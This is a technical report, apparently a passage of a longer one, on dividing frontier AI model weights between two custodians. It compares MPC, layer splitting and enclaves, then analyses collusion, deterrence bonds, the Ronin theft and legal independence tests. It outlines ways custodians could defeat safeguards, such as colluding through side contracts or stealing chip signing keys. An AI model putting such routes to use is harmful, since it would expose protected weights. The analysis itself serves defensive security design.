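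The same sum shows that the dealer, which has only random numbers on its own, can work out every weight with the help of either custodian. Adding a dealer therefore raises the number of pairs that can collude from one to three. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), which describes a system among the fastest available, assumes a "conceptual dealer" and leaves open who it would be. That's normal in research on speed, but a real custody agreement would have to name someone.

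Two custodians can also make triples without a dealer, using homomorphic encryption or a related technique called oblivious transfer. Security then depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve, which secret sharing avoids. The one-time keys for comparisons are harder to make this way, because the custodians need a round of messages for every binary digit. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, conclude that this preparation takes far more resources than running the model.

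Xue and colleagues propose putting the dealer inside a small protected module next to each server's graphics processor. They estimate that this cuts the material the custodians receive for one run of BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, from 37.6 GB to under 1 MB. But the modules have access to the values they process, and the security proof doesn't cover physical attacks on the modules. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the design moves trust to the modules rather than removing it. An arrangement built this way would have much the same weakness as an enclave.

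### Custodians who peek and custodians who cheat

Most published speeds assume that each custodian runs the agreed software correctly and at worst studies the messages it receives. Cryptographers call such a party semi-honest, as opposed to a malicious party, which also sends false messages.

A false message can leak secrets as well as spoil the answer. A custodian might alter a number so that it causes an error only if some secret value is large, then check whether the output is wrong. Xue and colleagues list other attacks available to whoever controls a server, such as replaying one-time material and swapping data after a check. A company that wants the other half of a valuable model has a motive to try these, so a semi-honest guarantee seems too weak for split custody.

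The usual protection is a tag on every secret number. Say the tag is the number multiplied by a secret key of 7, so that a weight of 3 has a tag of 21, or 10 modulo 11. The custodians hold the key and the tag only as shares. If A adds 1 to the weight, it has to add 7 to the tag to hide the change, but it doesn't know the key. A guess would be right one time in 11. Xue and colleagues use a modulus of about two billion billion and three tags per number, which makes a lucky guess practically impossible.

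When a check fails, the run stops. A cheating custodian can therefore still block the service, but either custodian can do that under split custody anyway. Checking also requires more one-time material. In Xue and colleagues' model, the material for one run of BERT-base rises from 17.1 to 37.6 GB, and the time over a local network rises from 18.8 to 43.9 seconds, most of it spent delivering the material. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) report better results for Mosformer, which guards against cheating and matches or beats several semi-honest systems on BERT and GPT-2, but that comparison covers only the online phase, after the preparation. Tags don't prevent two custodians from sending each other their shares.

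### What it costs now

*PUMA* (2023) reported the first run of a seven-billion-weight language model, LLaMA-7B, under MPC. Generating one token from an eight-token input took around 200 seconds on three servers.

Ma and colleagues have since run the slightly larger LLaMA-3.1-8B on a 64-token input, about 50 words, in 10.6 seconds, with one graphics processor per party. The run also used up 160 GB of one-time material, which took another 6.6 seconds to generate. Delivering that material over a link that carries 1 GB per second would take a further 160 seconds. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) uses a price of $0.02 per gigabyte for Amazon's fast dedicated connections, at which delivery would cost about $3.20. RAND's estimate for ordinary use was under half a cent per thousand tokens.

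It isn't entirely clear whether these figures include the overhead of hiding the weights. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise. But their software replaces only the comparison-type steps of an earlier system, which Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues designed in *SIGMA* to protect proprietary models as well as inputs. The amount of one-time material also suggests that the weights were hidden. It was 83 GB for 16 tokens, 109 GB for 32 and 160 GB for 64, or about 1.6 GB per token plus a fixed 57 GB. That fixed amount is close to the 64 GB that eight billion 64-bit numbers, one to mask each weight, would take up. The large-model runs may therefore already include most of the overhead. If they don't, the custodians would have to add the triples, the extra exchange for each layer and the tripled multiplication work.

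The custodians don't have to repeat the fixed part for every request. Because the weights stay the same, they could keep one mask for each weight and open the difference between the weight and its mask once. The dealer would then have to store the masks for the whole model, and anyone who stole them and broke into one custodian could rebuild the model.

Distance between the two parties also adds a large delay. Ma and colleagues ran BERT-base, which has 110 million weights, in 1.15 seconds with both parties at the same site. They calculate that it would take 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a wide-area link with a 4-millisecond round trip. Their formula implies roughly 1,100 message exchanges. A 4-millisecond round trip is only possible if the parties are within a few hundred kilometres of each other. Tang and colleagues measured nearly 35 milliseconds between Southern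 California and Seattle. At that distance, waiting for messages would alone take about 39 seconds.

Huang and colleagues argue that long distances between servers are the realistic case, since it is hard to guarantee that servers on one site, perhaps under one provider, will not collude. They estimated times for BERT-base with 128 tokens by running both parties on one machine and adding the time for network communication. The table compares function secret sharing with an older method that handles comparisons by converting shares into binary digits.

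| Link (round trip, bandwidth) | Function secret sharing, running only | Including preparation | Older method, running only | Including preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, 0.02 ms, 1 GB/s | 2.3 s | 24 s | 8.2 s | 9.1 s |
| Long distance, 70 ms, 70 MB/s | 47 s | 301 s | 232 s | 243 s |
| Long distance, 70 ms, 1 GB/s | 34 s | 55 s | 186 s | 187 s |
| Long distance, 70 ms, 50 GB/s | 33 s | 38 s | 182 s | 183 s |

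Once the keys are in place, raising the bandwidth from 70 MB to 50 GB per second hardly helps, because the custodians still spend most of the time waiting for messages to cross the country. They can raise throughput by processing many requests together, so that each exchange serves all of them, but an individual customer doesn't get an answer any sooner. With 128 requests at a time, throughput on the fastest long-distance link rose 25-fold with function secret sharing and 51-fold with the older method.

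A service also has to make keys as fast as it uses them. For a small image classifier on the slow link, Huang and colleagues found that throughput fell from about 6 requests a second to 0.4 when the stored keys ran out. In a simulated workload, some jobs then waited over 300 seconds.

### The largest models so far

The largest language model in the published results gathered here is Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, which SIGMA ran in 38 seconds. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) surveyed eight other cryptographic systems for running language models and found that only two had reached seven billion weights. If time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would take about 22 minutes to process the 64-token input that took LLaMA-3.1-8B 10.6 seconds, and then more time to generate each new token.

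That estimate assumes that every token uses every weight. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many alternative blocks, called experts. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why MPC can lose this saving in computation: the choice of expert reveals something about the customer's text, and hiding the choice by running every expert removes the saving. With its method, a model 63 times larger took 15.2 times as long to run. Split custody might do better still because it aims to protect the weights, so the custodians could let each other see which expert runs, although this would reveal a little about the weights that make the choice.

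Many published speeds are for an easier problem, in which one party can read the weights. In the two-party systems Shen and colleagues describe, the model's owner computes with its own readable weights while the customer hides the input. In Huang and colleagues' tests of fully homomorphic encryption, the server also keeps the weights in readable form.

Weaker secrecy also allows faster inference. In *PermLLM*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran ChatGLM-6B at about 3 seconds per token, over a network with a 10-millisecond round trip, by doing some steps on the actual values in a randomly shuffled order. More conventional methods remained slow. *Comet* (2025) reports that Llama2-7B took more than an hour to produce 16 tokens from a 512-token input, with communication taking over 90 percent of the time.

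Training on shares is further behind. SecureML, one of the first systems to train neural networks under MPC, handled networks much smaller than today's language models. The nearest result for large language models is *SecP-Tuning* (2025), which covers prompt tuning, a technique that adjusts a short sequence of numbers placed in front of the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A developer who wanted to use MPC would therefore have to train the frontier model in the ordinary way, then destroy the complete copies as premise 5 requires.

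### Passing activations between layer holders

If A holds the first half of the layers and B the second, each can run its half at normal speed. For each token, LLaMA-3.1-8B would pass 4,096 numbers from A to B, or 8 KB at 16 bits each, compared with 1.6 GB of one-time material under MPC. B then sends the new token back to A, so each token requires one round trip. Even a 70-millisecond round trip is bearable. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 milliseconds per word, roughly reading speed, as the standard a language model should meet.

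Petals, a system that runs models across volunteers' computers, has reached 6 tokens per second on a 70-billion-weight model, according to Long and colleagues. Two professional data centres with a good connection should be faster. Petals has no protection against someone collecting all the layers.

This route can also avoid the complete copy at the end of training. In simulation, Long and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2, up to the XL version, with their changing matrices between the stages. With the matrices that worked best, the final error was almost the same as in normal training (3.17 against 3.16 for the XL model), and training took 1.6 percent longer. GPT-2 XL is tiny by current standards, but no comparable result exists for training on secret shares.

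So layer splitting passes the test of premise 3, but model completion still threatens premise 2. Long and colleagues also warn that dividing a model obstructs inspection, because nobody can examine all the weights for unwanted behaviour. An auditor looking for the secret loyalties in the Forethought report would need both custodians to cooperate, or would have to judge the model by its outputs.

### Joining the parts inside an enclave

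The custodians can also rebuild the model inside an enclave. They hold shares of the decryption key and release them only to software they have both approved. Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about what it is running, makes this possible.

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from September 2026, lays out the steps. Pogorelec describes them for a single key broker, the service that holds the key:

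1. The protected software asks the broker for a challenge, a number that is valid only once.

2. The processor, and the graphics chip if the rules require it, sign evidence that ties together the challenge, a fingerprint of the running software, and a temporary key for receiving secrets.

3. The broker checks the signatures, the certificates behind them, whether anyone has revoked those certificates, and whether the evidence is fresh.

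4. If everything matches the model builder's conditions, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that software can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

With split custody, each custodian would run its own broker and release only its own 32-byte share. Both would need to know which source code a fingerprint stands for, or they couldn't tell what software they were approving. OPAQUE reports that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. A custodian would want this property because it could then build the source code itself and check that the fingerprint matches. The brokers act only when the software starts, so how it handles later requests depends on the rules inside it.

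The evidence that the standard works is mixed. OPAQUE says it has carried out the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker, because it uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and runs the broker and the protected software in one ordinary program. The public test suite has 91 checks of the protocol's logic, but it also uses synthetic certificates and skips the graphics chip's cryptographic verification. A custodian would need to repeat the tests on the machines it planned to use.

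Speed is not an obstacle. Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4 to 8 percent loss of throughput on H100 chips. On ordinary Intel processors running Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights, the loss was generally under 10 percent. It rose to 12 to 24 percent when the work was split across two processors, partly because everything sent between them has to be encrypted. Frontier models need many more chips than these tests used. Two terabytes of weights would fill at least 25 H100s with 80 GB of memory each, and every chip and link would have to be inside the protected boundary.

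Enclaves fall short on security. Chrapek and colleagues point out that enclaves lack the formal guarantees of MPC, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from them. Some used side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or patterns of memory use. Others used transient-execution attacks, which exploit work that a processor does in advance and then discards, because that work can leave traces of private data. Chip makers can fix some of these flaws with updates, but new ones keep appearing.

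Physical attacks are a particular concern for split custody because somebody has to house the machines. If custodian A houses them, the organisation the arrangement is meant to restrain has unlimited time alone with the hardware. A neutral data centre would solve that problem but add another party to trust.

Stealing the chip's signing key would be worse than reading one machine's memory, because the thief could imitate an approved enclave on an ordinary computer. Both brokers would accept the false evidence and send the thief their key shares. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature does not show whether the key behind it is authorised or was extracted from the hardware by an attacker, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved this.

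The manufacturer is in a similar position, without needing to attack anything. The brokers accept a chip as real because its maker has certified it, and they rely on the maker's design to keep the operator out. A manufacturer that certified a false chip, or lost control of its certification keys, could let someone collect both shares even if each custodian followed its rules. Buying the processor and the graphics chip from different companies doesn't help much, since the processor handles the decryption key and the graphics chip holds the readable weights, so a serious flaw in either could expose the model.

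## What non-collusion means and why it is hard to verify

Two custodians who collude can defeat split custody no matter how they run the model. They can add up their shares, exchange their layers, or release their key shares to an enclave whose software copies the weights out. Premise 4 of the case for split custody is that they never collude.

### The formal assumption

Cryptographers imagine an adversary who controls some of the servers and sees all their data. With two servers, the adversary may control either one but not both. *Silent Guardians* (2026), which describes a two-server system for running decision trees (a simple kind of model), calls this assumption inherent to such designs, since the two servers together can always rebuild the secret.

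In *MORSE* (2024), a scheme for computing on shares, non-collusion means that the servers give each other no information except what the protocol requires. A custodian could break this assumption without handing over its whole share, by revealing a single layer or confirming the other custodian's guess about one.

Some protections still work when the two parties collude. In *Silent Guardians*, any change that two colluding servers make to the output is detectable. A similar check might show customers that the custodians had substituted a different model, but it wouldn't show that they had copied the original.

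A security proof assumes that the adversary has access to one server, say A's, and shows that what it sees there doesn't help it learn the secret. The proof also assumes that the adversary has no access to B's server. This second assumption has to be justified by something outside the mathematics, and papers often discuss it in a few sentences.

*P²RAG* (2026), which covers searches of private documents, quotes a 2011 Microsoft paper's list of reasons why two parties might not collude. Collusion might be physically infeasible, too expensive, illegal or against their business interests, and attackers who break into the two systems separately might be unable to coordinate. As commercial examples, *P²RAG* gives Signal, a messaging service that uses enclaves from different hardware platforms to avoid trusting a single manufacturer, and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that divides control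 of a wallet between its own server and the user's device. These are useful precedents for surviving a faulty chip or a stolen phone, but two custodians of a valuable model have a motive to help each other, whereas a wallet user has no motive to help Coinbase steal from her.

*Practical Two-party Privacy-preserving Neural Network Based on Secret Sharing* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) justifies assuming non-collusion on the grounds that two companies can have a "naturally hostile relationship". Its example is an insurer and an internet company, each with customer data the other would like. If these companies pool their data, each gives away something it owns, whereas two custodians who pool their shares of a model both get the complete model. A rival AI company would have the most use for the other share, even though its hostility might make it look like an ideal custodian.

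### Four ways the assumption can fail

The formal definition doesn't distinguish between the ways an adversary might come to control both servers, though in practice they call for different defences.

Collusion can be a deliberate agreement, in which the custodians, or people inside them, decide to combine their parts of the weights. Neither company has to make that decision itself, since one employee on each side with enough access could do it.

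Under *common control*, one person or company directs both custodians, perhaps through ownership or a shared supplier. Investigators would find no secret deal between the custodians, because one party makes the decisions for both. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) excludes this case from its scheme against collusion and says that security is then impossible.

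In a *double break-in*, an outsider gets into both organisations. This can happen even if the custodians have kept every promise they made, and the penalties they face don't deter the thief.

*Compulsion* occurs when an authority orders both custodians to hand over or use their parts. They may object, but a contract that punishes them for obeying the law is unlikely to help much.

Only the first of these is collusion in the everyday sense, so a custodian can truthfully swear that it has never conspired with anyone without ruling out the other three.

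### The same act, permitted and forbidden

Custodians have to cooperate to run the model, and the messages they exchange can look the same whether the cooperation is proper or not.

For example, when the providers refresh their shares, A has to send B a random number for each weight. If A sends its share of each weight instead, B can recover the weights, but someone watching the line sees random-looking numbers either way. For a model with a trillion weights, A would send B 2 TB in both cases.

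Even a full rebuild might be legitimate, for example to recover from a hardware failure or to let an inspector examine the model. Dziembowski and colleagues define an illegal reconstruction as one outside the situation agreed with the dealer, their term for whoever divided the secret. Whether a rebuild is legitimate therefore depends on that agreement, which has to cover who may approve one, for what purpose, and what happens to the copy afterwards.

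A rule against rebuilding the model would leave a large gap, because the custodians can run the model on their shares for a secret customer without rebuilding it. They would use the same software and the same kinds of messages as for a paying customer. The agreement therefore has to cover each use of the model as well as each movement of the shares.

### Why a breach leaves no trace

If two custodians secretly combine their shares, each still has its original share and the service works as before. As Dziembowski and colleagues point out, the developer can't detect this unless it can read the messages between them. Proving it to a judge is even harder. *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* (Mangipudi, Lu and Kate, 2021) describes the same weakness in services that hold encrypted messages until some condition is met. The agents who run such a service can collude to open messages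 early, choose which ones to open, and escape detection.

Monitoring the connection between the custodians might help detect collusion if they had no other reason to communicate. *Silent Guardians* presents this as an advantage of its design, in which the servers don't exchange messages. Custodians who run a model on shares exchange messages throughout the day, and a 32-byte key share would be hard to notice among them. They could also avoid the connection by carrying a disk across town. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) say that leakage through a hidden channel is often impossible to detect.

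Ten years without a detected leak is weak evidence that the custodians have not colluded. An outsider might eventually find a copy of the model online or notice a suspiciously similar product, but custodians who colluded carefully would keep the copy private.

By then it would also be too late, since nobody can recall the copy. The custodians have to keep their shares separate for as long as the model is worth taking, but an attacker or a pair of conspirators needs to succeed only once.

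### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose, for illustration, that each custodian has a 5 percent chance of being compromised in a given year. If the two events are independent, the chance that both are compromised that year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. That is a twentieth of the risk of leaving the whole model with one custodian.

Now suppose that one percentage point of each custodian's 5 percent comes from something that would compromise both at once, such as a flaw in software they both use. In the other 99 percent of years, each custodian must have a 4.04 percent chance of a separate compromise, because 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404 = 0.05. The chance that both fail is then

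0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404² = 0.0116, or about 1.16 percent.

Each custodian is as secure as before, but the joint risk is more than four times as high. Splitting the model now cuts the risk to about a quarter of what a single holder would face, instead of a twentieth.

The shared cause accounts for most of the remaining joint risk. If both custodians halved their separate risks to 2.02 percent, the joint risk would fall only from 1.16 to 1.04 percent. Halving the shared risk instead would lower it to about 0.66 percent. Adding a third custodian whose share was also necessary would lower the joint risk from 1.16 to 1.01 percent, assuming the same flaw affected all three.

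Over five years, a yearly risk of 0.25 percent grows to 1.2 percent, and a yearly risk of 1.16 percent grows to 5.7 percent. The 1.2 percent figure assumes that the custodians refresh their shares every year, so both compromises must happen in the same year. If they never refresh their shares, the compromises can happen in different years. Each custodian then has a 22.6 percent chance of being compromised at least once in five years, so the joint risk is 5.1 percent even with full independence.

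Multiplying the two custodians' probabilities of compromise is only reasonable for separate break-ins. An agreement between the custodians, a common owner or an order to both could compromise both at once, and good results in two security audits are little help in estimating how likely that is.

### Mutual blackmail and the fear of being cheated

Since nobody can observe non-collusion directly, cryptographers have looked for ways to deter collusion. *MORSE* relies on mutual blackmail. If A reveals its share to B, B has evidence of a leak and can use it to have A penalised and take A's customers. B faces the same risk if it reveals its share to A, so each should be too afraid of the other to make the first move.

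A share is a random-looking number, so B can't prove where it came from. The developer could digitally sign each share before handing it out, but A can remove the signature and send only the number, as Dziembowski and colleagues note. The colluders could also use multi-party computation (MPC) to compute what they want from their shares without either seeing the other's. And a dishonest developer who knew A's share could give it to B and have A punished for something A didn't do.

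Rational secret sharing, which Joseph Halpern and Vanessa Teague introduced in 2004, deals with the opposite problem of how to get selfish parties to cooperate when they are supposed to rebuild the secret from their shares. Each would rather receive the other's share than send its own, so both may hold back. Dziembowski and colleagues call this the dual of their own problem.

That reluctance gives split custody a little protection, since A might fear sending its share and getting nothing in return. But the custodians could easily get around it. If the model were 2 TB, they could swap their shares a gigabyte at a time and check that each rebuilt piece looks like weights rather than noise, so neither would ever risk much more than the latest gigabyte.

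### Tracing a share that someone sold

*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan) starts with a different story. Alice has divided her data among several servers. Trudy offers $100 for each share and supplies a program that disguises the shares so that Alice can't prove who sold them. Bob, who runs one of the servers and is short of money, sees no reason to refuse.

They build each share from two parts, one containing a secret that only the server knows and the other a secret that only Alice knows. Alice's secret lets her trace a server that sells its share, and the server's secret stops her from framing an honest server. To trace a seller, she needs Trudy's program and the disguised shares that Trudy collected, which she might get if Trudy resold them or the police seized them.

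For split custody, tracing could only help when one custodian sells its share to an outsider who hopes to get the other share elsewhere. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that tracing becomes meaningless once enough servers combine their shares to rebuild the secret, and they leave joint computation by the servers to later work. Their construction also needs a threshold of at least four, so it doesn't work for two custodians. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) reports that it is easy to build programs like Trudy's that defeat the tracing guarantees of all previous schemes. It offers stronger guarantees, but these also apply only to groups that hold too few shares to rebuild the secret alone.

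### Snitching

Dziembowski and colleagues address the harder case, in which the shareholders have everything they need to reconstruct the secret. Their scheme is designed so that any illegal reconstruction gives at least one participant proof against another.

The scheme relies on hash functions, which turn an input into a short, scrambled number. Rebuilding the secret takes a huge number of hashes. An ordinary computer calculates them very quickly, but calculating them on shares under MPC is extremely slow. Colluders who don't want to wait have to let one participant do the hashing on its own machine. That participant ends up with a list of inputs it could only have obtained through the illegal reconstruction, and it can send the list to a judge as evidence. The judge might be a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds a deposit from each shareholder and confiscates the deposit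 of anyone proved guilty.

The scheme suits secrets that have to stay hidden for a limited time, such as sealed bids or votes, much better than it suits model weights. After the first authorised reconstruction, proof that someone had reconstructed the weights would no longer be evidence of a violation, so the protection would end. The scheme also works by making MPC on the secret impractical, but split custody needs MPC to run the model on shares. At most, the custodians could use the scheme for a model in storage.

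Two colluders could also let an enclave do the hashing and delete the list. The scheme belongs to a line of work that looks for functions that are hard to compute inside enclaves as well as under MPC, but enclaves slow language models only slightly and seem unlikely to slow hashing much more. Bormet and colleagues have since extended the scheme to colluders who use a trusted third party, which might close this gap.

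The deterrent still depends on one custodian reporting the other. If B sends its data to A and A does the hashing, A has proof against B, but B may have none against A. A can then report B, take its deposit and keep the model. The hope is that B foresees this and refuses to send the data. This threat does not deter two custodians who trust each other or answer to the same owner. Bormet and colleagues state that the guarantee requires that no large group of parties holding shares trust each other, and with only two custodians, even a group of two is too large.

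### How large a bond would have to be

Gong, Kate and colleagues, in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, drop the assumptions about how the parties collude. Their scheme rewards the first participant who proves knowledge of the secret and fines all the others. Colluders then race to report, and anyone who doesn't expect to be first should not collude. The scheme needs only a report, so it also covers collusion through secret meetings or disks carried across town.

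The fine has to be large. Let V be the most the secret is worth to a participant. Their mechanism deters collusion if

½ × (fine + service fee − reward) > V.

The factor of one half is there because, when two colluders race to report, at least one has no better than an even chance of reporting first. That colluder gains V for certain but has at least an even chance of paying the fine. If a model is worth $1 billion to each custodian, the reward is $100 million and the fee is negligible, the fine must exceed $2.1 billion.

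If V were only GPT-4's training cost of $78 million, with the same reward, the fine would have to exceed $256 million, which a large cloud company could post. But training cost is a poor measure of what a model is worth to someone who wants to misuse it. Davidson and colleagues worry about leaders who would use AI to seize a country, and no one can say what bond would match that. The person who gains also may not be the one who pays. An executive might risk the company's bond for a private purpose, or a government might promise to reimburse the company.

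The mechanism also assumes that the participants care about money. Gong and colleagues allow for some who don't, whom they call malicious, but only up to two fewer than the threshold, which means none in a two-of-two split. Suppose that a foreign agent inside A offers to pool shares with B and doesn't mind if A pays a fine. B can accept, report A first, and end up with both the model and the reward. Their second mechanism, which better protects innocent parties from fines, can't tolerate a malicious custodian in a two-of-two split either. Gong and colleagues also assume that no outside party, such as a government, upsets the incentives.

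*Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) points out that colluders can use a contract of their own to deter reporting. Suppose V is $100 million and each custodian has posted a $120 million bond. A custodian that reports the other can gain at most the other's bond. Before pooling their shares, the two therefore each put another $120 million into a side contract that destroys the money if anyone reports, so neither can profit from reporting.

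A and B can lock up even less money in the side contract if only A will end up with the proof. A reports B, collects B's $120 million bond and, under the side contract, pays back a little over $20 million. B has lost $120 million but gained the model and the repayment, so it comes out slightly ahead. A has the model and most of B's bond. To make sure A keeps its word, the side contract only has to hold the $20 million or so by which the bond exceeds V.

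Kelkar and colleagues prove that no bond of fixed size is safe against a large enough side contract, even if reports are anonymous and identify every colluder. Bonds are much more effective, however, when many participants must all collude. With 1,000 participants, an extra $1,000 on each bond forces the colluders to find side deposits of about $1 million each. With two custodians, an extra dollar on each bond adds only a dollar to the side deposit they need.

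One of their positive results looks relevant to unauthorised use. It concerns servers that provide a permanent service, with a public record of every request, and a client who bribes them to process a request off the record. The servers' bonds can stay in place indefinitely, but few clients would agree to lock up a side deposit forever. Once a client gets its deposit back, it can report the servers. The report only works if the output proves its own origin, as a digital signature does. An ordinary text answer from a language model doesn't, and a judge would need access to the model to check where it came from.

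Collusion is hard to prove for model weights in general. If knowing the secret counts as proof, anyone else who has ever known it could make a false accusation. Kelkar and colleagues raise this problem for a customer who backs up a wallet key with a committee and keeps the key herself. She can give the key to one member, have that member accuse the rest, and split the reward. They leave this case to future work. A developer that trained a model and secretly kept a copy would be in the same position.

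They also admit that some values can't be estimated in advance and that sudden changes in value may make a good mechanism impossible. A model's value to a thief could fall within months as rivals catch up, or jump when someone discovers a dangerous capability. A bond set at the start would soon be wrong by an unknown amount.

### Designs that avoid the assumption

Some systems let several parties compute together without assuming that any of them will refrain from colluding. *Pencil* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one that lets a company train a model on data from several banks or phone operators without any of them revealing its records. In many earlier systems, everyone sent shares to a few outside servers, and in most of those systems two colluding servers could expose everything.

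Pencil has no outside servers. At each training step, the company works with one data owner, using secret sharing and homomorphic encryption, and it can switch to a different owner at the next step. The data owners can't get the company's weights even if they all conspire, and the company can't get an owner's records by conspiring with other owners. Both protections assume that the parties run the protocol correctly, even if they share what they see.

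Liu and colleagues retrained the image classifier ResNet-50 for a new task within eight hours. That is respectable for private training, but the model has only 23 million weights.

Pencil avoids the non-collusion assumption because each party guards its own secret and doesn't have to rely on others to keep it. For the same reason, it doesn't suit split custody. The company receives the complete weights after every training step and can run the finished model alone, which split custody is meant to prevent.

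Liu and colleagues mention another solution, in which everyone with something to protect holds a share and all the shares are necessary. This slows training considerably, but no group can act without the party it wants to cheat. A developer could protect its property this way by holding a third share alongside the two custodians. The public would hold no share, so it couldn't stop the three holders from using the model against it if they all agreed to.

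## How independent two custodian organisations must be

A regulator can find out who owns two custodians, who pays them and who can log in to their servers, and can reject a pair whose ties would let one person or one intruder reach both parts of the weights. Even then, nobody can watch the custodians closely enough to be sure that they never pool their parts.

### The Ronin theft

In March 2022, a thief defeated a system of divided control and stole cryptocurrency worth $625 million (Blockworks, *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*). The system protected a bridge that players of the online game Axie Infinity used to move money in and out of Ronin, a blockchain built for the game by its developer, Sky Mavis. The bridge held players' deposits on the Ethereum blockchain and released money only if five of nine validators, computers with one signing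 key each, approved the withdrawal (Fortune, 2022).

Sky Mavis controlled four of the nine validators. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, the attacker tricked a Sky Mavis employee with a phishing message and worked through the company's systems to reach those four. The attacker still needed one more signature.

The fifth signature came from the Axie DAO, a separate organisation associated with the game. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle and asked the DAO to help distribute free transactions, so the DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf. This arrangement ended in December, but according to Ronin's *Community Alert*, nobody revoked the permission, so it still worked in March.

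Ronin's *Back to Building* reports that on 23 March the attacker withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Nobody noticed for six days, until a user tried to withdraw money and couldn't.

Ronin's threshold was five keys, but the attacker obtained all five by breaking into one company, Sky Mavis. Even without the forgotten permission, the attacker would have needed to break into only Sky Mavis and one of the other five validators. A regulator should therefore test the live systems to count how many organisations an attacker must break into. A reviewer who relied on the paperwork in March 2022 would have concluded that the DAO's arrangement had ended in December, although the permission still worked.

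Sky Mavis said afterwards that it would require eight signatures out of nine. If it had kept its four keys, an attacker who stole them would still have needed keys from four of the other five validators. It also planned to expand to 100 validators, according to The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022). More validators help only if different organisations run them and none can sign for another. With only two custodians, one leftover permission can give either of them the other's part of the weights.

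### Legal models of independence

US law defines independence for several other purposes, and the rules for company auditors are among the strictest. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not accept an auditor if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt its impartiality. An audit firm also may not own any shares in a client, take a fee that depends on what it finds, or keep the books that it audits. If a member of the audit team takes a senior finance job at the client, the firm generally can't audit that client for a year.

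A custody regulator could copy the auditor rules that ban shareholdings, impose a waiting period on staff, and forbid running the other party's systems. But auditor rules are meant to protect judgement rather than secrets, so they allow an auditor and its client to store data with the same cloud company. If two custodians did that, both parts of a model could be exposed. The rules also let the client pay the auditor, although at listed companies a committee of outside directors must hire the auditor.

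The SEC's custody rule covers investment advisers who control their clients' money. An adviser generally has to keep the money with a bank, broker or similar institution, which sends statements to the clients at least quarterly. In many cases, an independent accountant must also make an unannounced visit each year and report any serious discrepancy to the SEC within one business day.

The rule lets an adviser use an affiliated company as custodian, usually with extra checks. Its conditions for treating that affiliate as operationally independent would suit model weights well:

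- The adviser's creditors have no claim on the clients' assets.
- The adviser's staff can't reach the assets or control what happens to them.
- Staff with access at the two companies don't answer to the same supervisor.
- The adviser's staff hold no position at the custodian and don't share its premises.

The surprise visits would be less useful, because they would reveal a missing share of the weights but not a copied one. Copying the rule's definition of control would also be a mistake. It presumes control at 25 percent of the votes, so it could miss a large investor, who may hold non-voting stock.

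Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US competition law from 1914, bars anyone from being a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions where the competing sales are small. The US competition authorities also apply the ban to an investment firm that sends different people to the two boards. A custody rule could use the same ban, but it would have to cover companies that don't compete, and also board observers, whom the Act doesn't mention. It would also need a shorter deadline than the Act's, which lets a shared director stay for up to a year after the two companies become competitors.

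Independent bond trustees are the closest model for a custodian that works for the public. Under the Trust Indenture Act of 1939, a company that sells bonds to the public usually has to appoint a trustee to act for the bondholders. The trustee may not control the company, be under its control, or have the same controlling owner. This model would give a custodian a legal duty to someone other than its shareholders. But the trustee has to resolve other conflicts, such as lending to the company, only after a default, and it then has 90 days to remove the conflict or resign. That would be too long for a custodian of model weights, because someone could copy them in far less time.

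Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose "financially disinterested trustees" can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. They would be a poor choice to hold the second part of Anthropic's weights, because a body that chooses most of a company's board isn't independent of that company. In addition, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

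### Tests a regulator could apply

The table lists tests for a pair of custodians, based on these models and the lessons of Ronin. The numerical limits are illustrations, since no law sets any for model weights. Each test should also cover parent companies and subsidiaries, and the developer if it isn't a custodian.

| Tie | Possible limit | Failure it would prevent | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
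| Ownership and votes | No stake in each other, with or without votes; no outsider with over 5% of both | An owner directs both, or one custodian profits from the other's misuse | Share registers traced to the final owners, including options and convertible notes |
| Boards | No shared directors, officers or observers | One person pushes a decision through at both | Board lists, minutes, signed declarations |
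| Revenue | Under 5% of either custodian's revenue from the other | A custodian approves an improper request to keep a customer | Audited accounts, full contracts |
| Staff | Two-year wait before anyone with access joins the other custodian | An employee brings along passwords, knowledge or old loyalties | Payroll records, access lists |
| Administrator access | No account works at both; temporary permissions expire automatically | The Ronin failure | Permissions exported from live systems; attempts to log in across the boundary |
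| Cloud | Different hosts; neither custodian hosts the other | One host's staff, or someone who breaks into it, reaches both parts | Hosting contracts, site visits |
| Chips | Different makers for the machines that hold the parts | One hardware flaw opens both | Hardware and firmware inventories |
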